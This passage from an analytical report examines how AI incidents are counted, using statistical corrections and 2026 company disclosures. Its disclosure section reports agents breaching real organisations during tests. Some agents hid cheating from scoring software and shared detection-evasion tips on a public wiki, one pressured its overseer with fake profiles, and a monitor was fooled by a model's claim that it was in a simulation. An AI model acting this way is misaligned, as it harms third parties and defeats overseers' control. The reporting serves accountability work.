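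Publicity can also produce a surge of reports without any rise in harm, as has happened in company filings. Allmendinger and colleagues describe cybersecurity research which found that companies that disclosed a risk of attack were once more likely to suffer one later. The link weakened after the SEC issued cybersecurity guidance in 2011 and companies began to disclose the risk whatever their exposure. The same may be happening with AI. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, and 94% of these came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% came within twelve months after a similar incident involving the company. The fall in missed incidents since 2022 therefore reflects wider discussion of AI more than what companies learned from their failures.

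Duplicate reports and surges in reporting don't make up for missing reports, because they mostly involve different harms. Follow-up articles, lawsuits and copycat complaints add reports about a famous crash, but not about a postcode-based credit model that nobody noticed. In the invented example of the six filters, listing each crash twice would raise the ratio of crashes to such credit cases from 51 to 102.

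## What did AI companies' own disclosures in 2026 show about voluntary reporting?

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies searched the transcripts of their own tests, which record a model's written reasoning and actions, and published some of what they found. During tests, their models had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of real organisations.

### How one breach led to more disclosures

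On 16 July Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events but could not tell which model was behind it. They assumed an attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one.

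OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's later report, as covered in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), an internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and staff found evidence on 20 July that OpenAI's own models were responsible. The company announced this on 21 July, eight days after the main attack had ended.

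In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This fits the alert of 19 July, but Hugging Face's account had been public for three days by then.

Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for incidents on 23 July and said OpenAI's announcement had prompted the search. Within a day it had found three among 141,006 test runs. It began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and on 30 July published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which it urged other AI companies to search too.

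On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. By early September Meta had also publicised unauthorised access by its models, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Later that month the Indian Express reported the first such case at Google.

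OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department and that another had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Only Anthropic's first search has a documented link to another party's disclosure. The later searches fit the same pattern, but by then journalists and members of Congress were also asking questions, so companies had other reasons to look.

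Most of the disclosures came between July and October, but the incidents date back at least to January, so part of the surge came from companies searching for past incidents. Incidents may also have become more frequent, since OpenAI expects them to become more common as models get better at hacking.

### More searching, more incidents

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Those reviews found none of the three break-ins that the July search uncovered. The break-ins involved six runs, four of which attacked the same company.

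METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had agreed to investigate. In August, before the investigation began, Anthropic staff were gathering transcripts for METR when they found a set that the July search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, whereas the July post had dated the earliest incidents to April. Anthropic said it had used an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

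Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training exercises and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

The search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring but shows only that the method catches incidents like them. Anthropic also tested a different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this as true. The second stage of the search also relied on an AI model reading transcripts, so it could have missed an unfamiliar kind of incident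 in a similar way.

The search's count was also limited to incidents of "similar or worse severity". Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, from May and August, and the police tip, from July, a month after it published the search results. Either these incidents were less severe than the four break-ins or the search had not covered their transcripts. The four reported in September were therefore not the only times Anthropic's models had done something unauthorised on the internet.

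Anthropic published the number of cases it searched, which news-based databases lack. That number, and therefore the incident rate, depends on where the company looked. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while the seven runs behind all four incidents are about one in 69 million of the larger set. The second rate is lower mainly because most of the added transcripts came from work in which the model had little reason to attack anything.

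OpenAI's count also grew. A week after its first announcement, the company added that its models had used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident and for a few more accounts during other tests.

Anthropic revised its explanation as well as its count. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude had been told that it had no internet access and seemed to believe its targets were simulated. It also listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, most of which favored Anthropic. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and it regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. A database that copied the cause from the July post would now be out of date.

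### Who noticed first

Companies did not find all of these cases themselves. Hugging Face discovered its own breach, and the UK AI Security Institute reported what happened in its own tests. Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found a third case in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents.

*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026), a Reuters story published by CP24, reports that AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers. The agents used the wiki as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. The activity began in May, and the site's moderator was deleting pages by June.

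The researchers inferred that the agents were OpenAI's because about half of the usernames suggested a link to the company, much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards. The visits are the stronger evidence, since anyone can choose a username and many companies use the same cloud service. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. If so, they probably knew before 26 August, when OpenAI published its 37-page report on the Hugging Face incident.

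OpenAI replied that it could not respond meaningfully to research it had not been allowed to read. It also said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report. That is a reasonable explanation for leaving it out of the report, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing about the wiki elsewhere. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI staff, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged one.

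Outsiders could find the wiki case because the agents had written on a public page. Anthropic's break-ins left no public trace, and the two organisations it had made contact with by 30 July had not noticed anything. In the Mythos 5 incident, the public site for Python software automatically removed a malicious package that the model had uploaded, but nobody outside Anthropic learned that an AI model had written it during a test.

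Hugging Face, by contrast, noticed the attack but couldn't attribute it. Without OpenAI's announcement, the breach might still look like the work of an unknown criminal. Of the six filters, Hugging Face got the case past detection and OpenAI got it past attribution.

### The false murder tip

The gap between an event and its disclosure has several parts. The table shows them for the incidents with the clearest dates.

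| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Affected party knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Mainly 8–13 July | 20 July | Before 16 July | 16 July |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Philadelphia tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October | 9 October |

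In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. One page was on a police website about unsolved murders, and the model filled in its form as though it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded.

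Philadelphia police learned of the fake murder tip 81 days after an Anthropic model sent it. They criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). But Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic detected the tip only in late September. The company therefore took about ten weeks to notice the tip and probably one or two more to tell the police.

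A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would shorten the delay after discovery but not the delay before it. It might even lengthen the delay before discovery, because a company that doesn't look for incidents would never face the deadline. Anthropic began notifying victims three days after it found the break-ins on 24 July, but the earliest break-in dated from April.

The tip also shows the weakness of searching only where a company expects trouble. In July Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests because OpenAI's models had gone wrong in tests of that kind. The tip concerned a different kind of test, which involved filling in forms on random webpages.

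### What the invited investigators agreed to leave out

OpenAI first promised to publish a technical report after its review but gave no date, while people in the industry pressed for details (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). It also invited METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, to investigate how its agents had behaved. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They published a 91-page report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report.

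OpenAI gave METR and Redwood unusual access, sharing about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning and letting them talk to staff. OpenAI had written in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and broke in mostly to learn how the scoring software worked, so that they could hide their cheating. Some agents did look for answers, so OpenAI's July account was more incomplete than false, but it left out the attempts at concealment.

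Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agreement also excluded questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how effective OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. OpenAI also set the period, 7 to 13 July. Mission Local reports an 18-day period starting on 26 June, but Greenblatt says that nearly all the data came from the shorter one. Both periods exclude May, when OpenAI's agents had begun using unauthorised message boards, and the days after 13 July, when the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued.

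Greenblatt and his colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and their remit did not include checking its claims. Their report confirms nothing about what OpenAI's staff knew or how they responded, though readers could easily think the two reports confirm each other because they were published on the same day. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", but no independent investigator examined those signals under this agreement.

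Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, praised the outside report but told Mission Local that it "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures". The investigators had disclosed this limit. Greenblatt publicly listed the exclusions, said they had taken no payment from OpenAI, and called the access "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents".

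METR has since called for outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers had acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

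Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than OpenAI's was. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. It initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it needs, but both sides must agree to any extension.

Voluntary reporting seems least able to establish who knew what, and when. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked Anthropic again whether anyone there or at Irregular, which built the test environments, had seen odd activity before 23 July. Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question. One reason for such reticence, according to Hoefer, is that a candid report can show a plaintiff or prosecutor exactly what a company's engineers knew and when. Companies therefore have the most reason to withhold the facts that would best explain why an incident lasted so long.

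### Why publish at all?

Companies that publish incidents can look worse than companies that don't. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that, as of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only major developers to have disclosed models escaping from tests. It warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had had no incidents. Meta and Google disclosed cases within about two months.

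The two companies that disclosed early drew official scrutiny. California's attorney general announced an investigation into the OpenAI incident, members of Congress demanded records, and Casar's office alone sent Anthropic two letters. A company that had never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to explain. Outsiders would also have learned little from its silence, because they can't tell a company with nothing to report from one that never looked.

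OpenAI said it published to help people who defend computer systems understand the attack and to show what models could now do. The company would probably have struggled to stay silent anyway. Hugging Face had already told the police, hired forensic specialists and published its own account, so somebody might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI.

Fear of exposure explains less of Anthropic's decision to disclose, since the victims it had contacted had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic said that it wanted to disclose quickly, and it released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. It may also have hoped to look responsible compared with OpenAI, as the comparisons in its July post suggest. Whatever its motive, the public learned about real break-ins that only Anthropic could have reported.

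No law required companies to disclose these incidents. California's reporting law did not cover them because it excludes safety tests and applies only to the most serious harms. Without voluntary disclosure, the public would probably know only of an attack on Hugging Face by an unknown intruder, the British institute's findings and some strange edits to a German wiki. The White House has since told developers to disclose incidents immediately.

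Anthropic has also promised to regularly publish what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Fixed criteria would help with the problem its own count exposed. If readers also knew how many transcripts Anthropic had searched and how, a period without reported incidents would be some evidence that few had occurred.

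## Can incident counts be corrected to show how common harm is?

Anthropic could calculate a rate for its break-ins because it had every transcript it searched. Nobody has a record of every chatbot conversation, automated loan decision and driverless mile, so estimating how common AI harm is requires correcting the public counts. A count is the product of exposure, harm per unit of exposure and the probability that a harm is reported. Calculating the harm rate therefore requires knowing or guessing the other two.

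Suppose people use an AI product a million times in one year. One use in a thousand causes harm, and 2% of the harms end up in a database. The next year, people use it three million times, the company halves the rate of harm, and growing press interest doubles the share of harms that reach the database.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | × 3 |
| Share of uses that cause harm | 0.1% | 0.05% | × 0.5 |
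| Harms | 1,000 | 1,500 | × 1.5 |
| Share of harms recorded | 2% | 4% | × 2 |
| Records | 20 | 60 | × 3 |

The records triple even though each use has become half as risky. The number of harms has grown by half because use grew faster than the risk per use fell. The 60 records are a poor guide both to the 1,500 harms, which would matter to a regulator planning help for victims, and to the 0.05% risk per use, which would matter to someone deciding whether to use the product.

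If use of a product triples, the risk per use halves, and the share of harms that get recorded doubles, the number of records triples (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3). An analyst who knows the changes in use and reporting can divide the threefold rise in records by both to get 0.5, the true change in risk per use. For reporting, the analyst needs to estimate only how much the share of harms recorded has changed, not the share itself. An analyst who corrects for use but not for reporting gets 3 ÷ 3 = 1 and wrongly concludes that the product is no safer than before.

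### A rising count with no denominator

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one of the best-known annual surveys of the field, presents raw counts. One of its highlights is that documented AI incidents "continued to rise", from 233 in the AIID in 2024 to 362 in 2025. A second chart shows AIM's monthly incidents peaking at 435 in January 2026. Neither chart adjusts for how much people used AI.

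Stanford HAI warns that the AIID favours English-language media and highly visible cases. A reader could accept this warning about which incidents the AIID misses and still believe that harm had risen by 55% in a year. Stanford HAI also points out that both databases show a sharp increase, but this is weak confirmation because both depend on the news, and both counts would rise if newspapers became more interested in AI.

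The same chapter also contains a figure with a denominator. In a survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident in both 2024 and 2025. Among organisations with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey left out China and covered only incidents that managers knew about and admitted. Still, it suggests that incidents were becoming more frequent within a small group of organisations rather than spreading to new ones, which a raw count could not show.

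Atherton, the AIID editor who finds most of its incidents, told *TIME* that the rise in reported incidents was partly due to greater media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). Such caveats easily get lost. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that four days after an AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study.

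### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework to replace raw counts with separate estimates of harm and exposure. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. Their main example covers conversations in which American users seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these conversations per year the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them.

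The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in two successive periods from the best evidence available, ideally a direct measurement such as official crash filings. Failing that, the analyst combines partial sources or asks experts for a plausible range. If the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst stops and reports that they could not make an estimate.

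Finally, the analyst compares the two trends and gives the harm one of four labels.

| | Harm per use falling | Harm per use rising |
|---|---|---|
| Use rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Use falling | Receding | Concentrating |

A harm is "unclassifiable" if the direction of either trend is unclear.

In the self-harm example, the incident databases supplied only a minimum of a few individual cases a year. For the main estimate Mengesha and colleagues turned to company data:

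1. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, filled in the missing months and scaled the result up to all chatbots and down to the United States. This gave about 34 million American weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had said that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this share to every chatbot gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
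3. OpenAI had also tested how often its models gave undesired replies in such conversations. From these results they assumed that 60% of replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM entries | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| AIM individual cases | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| AIID entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| AIID individual cases | 2 | 6 | × 3 |
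| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |

Harm grew 1.7-fold while exposure grew threefold, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer is right.) The label is therefore "mitigating", although the number of bad replies rose by well over a million.

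Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by OpenAI's test results, so dividing harm by exposure gives those results back: 60% of replies in 2024 and 33% in 2025. The estimated number of users barely affects the answer. The example shows only that OpenAI's newer models did better on OpenAI's own test.

That test used "challenging" conversations, so ordinary ones probably went better, and the total of 4 million is probably too high. The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as fast as ChatGPT, but Google had published no comparable data for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. Companion apps such as Character.AI are a particular worry, because they are popular with teenagers and their makers design them to agree with users. The assumption matters more each year, since OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the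 two years.

Mengesha and colleagues give the "mitigating" label a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating". To get these figures, they guessed that the true number for harm very probably lay between half and double their estimate, and that their exposure estimate was very probably within a factor of 1.5 of the true number. They then drew random values within those ranges many times and classified each draw.

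With these inputs, harm per conversation fell in about 82% of draws and rose in about 14%. The weight on "mitigating" is lower, at 58.6%, because the model deliberately moves weight to "unclassifiable" when draws disagree. This is a sensible precaution, but the result depends heavily on the guesses. Allowing a factor of three for harm would have reduced the weight on "mitigating" to about 39%. The model also treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, although one estimate came from the other.

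The framework works better where somebody counts the harm directly. Driverless-car companies must report crashes to the American road-safety regulator, which recorded 537 for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. For these data, the framework gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%. The mileage is the weak point, because the researchers projected the 2025 figure from milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator.

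The method failed in the other three case studies by Mengesha and colleagues, which all ended as "unclassifiable". For wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, they found a handful of documented cases a year. Federal agencies alone had run some 60,000 searches over about five years, and nobody counts the searches by state and local police, who do most of them. For cyberattacks on large financial firms, one set of industry data showed breaches falling from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They attributed the fall to noise and to changes in who contributed data. For deepfake investment scams, they couldn't establish how many people the fraudsters had targeted.

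### Estimating what every list missed

The framework does not estimate how many incidents the databases miss, but a method called capture-recapture does. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 40% of the second batch carry marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of the fish in the lake. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies that used the method for tuberculosis, HIV and cancer.

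Suppose one database lists 200 incidents of some kind, another lists 150, and 60 incidents appear in both. The first database contains 60 of the second one's 150, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total would be 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. The two databases together list 290 different incidents, so about 210 would appear in neither.

Suppose there were another 1,500 incidents that could never reach the news, perhaps because the victims didn't know that an AI had made the decision. The lists would still contain 200 and 150 incidents and share 60. The estimate would still be 500, although the true total would be 2,000, because capture-recapture only estimates how many incidents the lists could have caught but didn't. Nothing in either list would reveal the error.

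Some AI harms plainly belong among the 1,500. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, notes that dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion build up slowly and rarely produce an event that anyone could report. A fourth database that also relied on news wouldn't help find them.

Researchers have faced a similar problem in counting deaths at sea. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses data on which reporting systems recorded each known fatal incident and how many people died in it. From the overlaps between systems, it estimates how many incidents no system recorded. But if some boats sink where no system could detect them, the overlaps provide no information about those sinkings.

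The estimate is too low when the lists draw on the same stories. If both databases had used the same news agencies, they might share 100 incidents instead of 60. The estimate would then be 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300, only 50 more than the 250 different incidents already listed. The AIID and AIM probably have this problem, since Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases' sources overlap substantially.

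Two databases that share no sources could still overlap too much, because famous incidents tend to reach both. In the next example, each database independently records 90% of 100 famous incidents and 10% of 900 obscure ones.

| | True number | In database A | In database B | In both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 |
| Obscure | 900 | 90 | 90 | 9 | 900 |
| All together | 1,000 | 180 | 180 | 90 | 360 |

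Combining the two groups gives an estimate of 360, only about a third of the true number. Estimating each group separately gives the right answer, and the migrant study also divides incidents into groups. But researchers must know which incidents were likely to be publicized, and the estimate is unreliable when few incidents appear in both databases. If six or 12 obscure incidents had happened to appear in both instead of nine, the estimate for that group would have been 1,350 or 675.

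Missed matches raise the estimate instead. AIM sometimes splits one event into several entries with different titles. If researchers missed 20 of the 60 shared incidents in the first example, the estimate would rise from 500 to 750.

With three lists, statisticians can allow for some of the dependence between them, as researchers did when they used American health-insurance data to estimate how many patients a cancer registry had missed. Researchers could try this for AI with the three databases that Allmendinger and colleagues merged. But a list from a source such as court files or insurance claims would be far more useful than a third list from the news, because it could contain incidents that no journalist had covered.

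### Modelling the missing cases, or assuming the worst about them

In economics, data are often missing for a reason, and in the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a well-known remedy. The usual example is women's wages. Researchers can see wages only for women who have jobs, and women who would earn little may be more likely to stay at home. A selection model uses data on all the women, with and without jobs, to estimate each one's chance of working, and then adjusts the wages for that chance. The model is most reliable if something affects whether a woman works but not what she could earn, and economists have often used the number of young children she has.

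Because dramatic AI incidents are more likely to make the news, a selection model might help to estimate how severe incidents are on average. The model would need a factor that affects reporting but not harm. A football World Cup might work, since it displaces news stories about faulty software without affecting the software's safety. The bigger obstacle is that the model would also need some basic facts about unreported incidents, which the databases don't contain. A complete register of AI systems in use would help, because researchers could then include the systems with no reported incident.

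Charles Manski, another economist, took a more cautious approach and asked what can be concluded from the data without assuming anything about the missing cases. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use an AI triage tool, 300 answer a survey, and 60 of those say that it harmed a patient. Assuming those answers are accurate, the true share of hospitals where the tool harmed a patient is between 6%, if it harmed no one at the other 700, and 76%, if it harmed a patient at all of them.

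This range is too wide to guide most decisions, but an explicit assumption can narrow it. For example, if we assume the hospitals that didn't reply were at least as likely to have had a problem as those that replied, the minimum rises from 6% to 20%. Critics can then challenge that assumption.

This method needs the total number of hospitals, and AI incident databases have no equivalent, so an analyst can only put limits on the reporting probability. The middle half of the studies of drug reactions found reporting rates between 2% and 18%. In the example of the AI product, the second year's 60 records would mean 3,000 harms at the lower rate and about 330 at the higher one, and the true number was 1,500. Using these limits for AI would be a guess, because they come from reporting by doctors.

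### Treating incidents like an epidemic

Health agencies rarely know how many people have a disease, since many never get tested, but they can often tell whether an outbreak is growing. Abraham and colleagues apply this idea to AI by describing six phases for a type of incident, beginning with no evidence that it occurs. It may then be rare, expand rapidly and become endemic, continuing at a steady level. Effective controls can make an endemic problem milder and eventually rare. A government could match its response to the phase without knowing the exact number of incidents.

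Their statistical model makes up to three corrections to the AIID's counts before assigning a phase. It uses past reporting delays to estimate how many recent incidents have yet to be reported. It divides the counts by a measure of exposure, where one exists. For deepfakes, it also uses the number of Google searches to remove the part of the trend that seems to follow public attention.

Abraham and colleagues tested the approach on self-driving cars because California requires companies testing them to report their collisions and mileage. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the AIID's monthly incidents had almost no relationship with the official collisions (correlation 0.123). Allowing for delays in news coverage raised the correlation to only 0.199. When the researchers assigned phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

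The two series covered slightly different things, which probably explains part of the mismatch. The AIID's included some crashes outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. It also never had more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded up to 22 collisions. With such small numbers, the AIID's count would fluctuate even if it caught a constant share of collisions. The test shows that the AIID's monthly figures are nearly useless for tracking driverless-car collisions, but not how much of the mismatch is due to changes in the share of collisions it caught.

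Abraham and colleagues concluded that no model of this kind is adequate on its own and that experts should decide the phase, using the model as one input. To show that this could work, they read the AIID's reports without using the official California data and picked out three turning points: Waymo's arrival on California's roads, a rival company's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Two of them matched important shifts in the official data. But the researchers had analysed that data for the same paper and presumably knew the industry's history, so experts who hadn't seen the data would provide a better test.

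No official count exists for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the stars that programmers had given to eight deepfake projects on GitHub, giving less weight to older stars. The corrected level of deepfake incidents jumped in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the next 43 months. They concluded that the problem had become endemic, and the result held when they varied the model's settings.

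Varying the settings shows that the arithmetic is stable, but not that the inputs measure the right things. GitHub stars reflect programmers' interest and may miss fraudsters who pay for a commercial voice-cloning app. Google searches may track public curiosity about deepfakes, but they don't measure how hard the AIID's editors looked for them.

### The insurers' ratio

Insurers need to know whether claims will grow as fast as the use of AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. They combined several data series into an index of incidents and several more into an index of use, setting both to 1 in 2023. Trout works for an AI insurance company.

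| Index | What went into it | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AIID entries on generative AI; OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures on bans, content moderation and child-protection reports; AI lawsuits | 3.77 |
| Use | Gemini and ChatGPT users; ChatGPT messages; amount of text that models processed; business spending on AI models (counted twice) | 19.26 |

Incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by just over 80% in two years. Trout and colleagues then removed each series in turn to check whether any one source was responsible. The ratio still fell every time, to between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. It also fell in 35 of the 36 versions with two series removed. In the exception, the remaining series had almost no data for 2023.

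These checks would not reveal a bias that the sources share, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the sources are biased. The companies' figures partly measure effort, since a company that spends more on detection will ban more accounts. Trout and colleagues argue that this inflates the incident index, so the true fall in the ratio may be steeper than measured. That is right for the company figures, but they also suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would make the fall look steeper than it was.

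The ratio fell to about a fifth of its 2023 level, so if harm per use had stayed the same, the share of harms that entered the index must have fallen about fivefold. A drop that large would be extraordinary for most sources, but perhaps not for the AIID, which has few contributors. Its entries on generative AI roughly doubled while business spending on AI models rose 25-fold. If harm had also risen 25-fold, the contributors could not have kept pace, so the series would have looked much the same whether or not AI had become safer.

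Lawsuits don't depend on the AIID's editors, and they grew only about threefold. But the lawsuit dataset includes copyright cases, such as one that the *Toronto Star* and others brought against OpenAI, which have little to do with how often a model fails in use. Trout and colleagues also compared OpenAI's moderation with its usage. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT's daily messages 5.8-fold. Actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth, though better detection may have hidden a larger improvement.

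The index gives fair grounds to think that recorded incidents are growing more slowly than use. Trout and colleagues go a little further and infer that AI is becoming more reliable per use, though they call this conclusion "directional but not definitive". They also note that a falling ratio of incidents to use doesn't rule out rarer but much worse losses, which matter most to an insurer.

### When a biased count still shows a trend

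A count that misses nearly all harms can still show the right trend if it always misses the same share. In the example of the AI product, suppose that 2% of harms had reached the database in both years. The records would have risen from 20 to 30, and dividing that 1.5-fold rise by the threefold growth in use gives 0.5, the correct change in harm per use. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that trends are more trustworthy than totals because stable biases cancel out, provided that the method of measurement stays fixed.

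The bias in AI incident records has rarely been stable. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, draws more of its records from one independent research site than from any other source, so its total depends partly on how much that site publishes. Companies with established disclosure programmes also appear more often. The registry's makers note that media attention, regulation, product adoption and researchers' tools change over time, and conclude that none of their counts can be used to estimate how common failures are.

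The companies' 2026 searches of old test transcripts will probably cause a sharp rise in any chart that plots incidents by date of disclosure. A chart by date of occurrence may undercount earlier break-ins if nobody searched for them as thoroughly.

If the reporting probability has changed by an unknown amount, a trend needs a margin for error. If records and use both tripled, while reporting could have changed by anything from a halving to a doubling, harm per use could have doubled or halved, so the count can't show whether it rose or fell. If records had risen 12-fold while use tripled, harm per use would have at least doubled under the same assumption. Large changes in harm can therefore be detected even if reporting has changed, but a 55% rise in records like the AIID's in 2025 is well within the range that changes in reporting could produce.

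Researchers could also measure the bias by taking a yearly sample of AI harms from a source that doesn't depend on the news, such as court filings, and checking how many of them the AIID had recorded. If the AIID had recorded 5% of the sample in one year and 10% in the next, they could halve the second year's count for that kind of harm before comparing the two years. The sample would have its own biases, since few victims sue, but it would at least reveal a sudden change in how hard people were looking for incidents.

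## Does making reports compulsory produce better evidence?

Compulsory reports, like court filings, can provide evidence of AI harms that doesn't depend on news coverage. In a few fields, governments have required such reports for long enough to show what they add. Four of the regimes in the table cover AI or similar software, and aviation has a much longer record of compulsory reporting.

| Regime | Who must report | What they must report |
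|---|---|---|
| American crash reporting for automated driving | 106 companies that the regulator has named | Crashes above a set severity in which the system had been in use |
| American medical device reporting | Manufacturers and hospitals | Deaths, serious injuries and, for manufacturers, some malfunctions |
| New York City's bias audit law | Employers that rely on software in hiring or promotion | A summary of a yearly bias audit, published online |
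| California's register of high-risk systems | State agencies | Automated systems that help make important decisions about people |
| American aviation accident reporting | Aircraft operators | Accidents and listed serious incidents |

### Crashes involving automated driving

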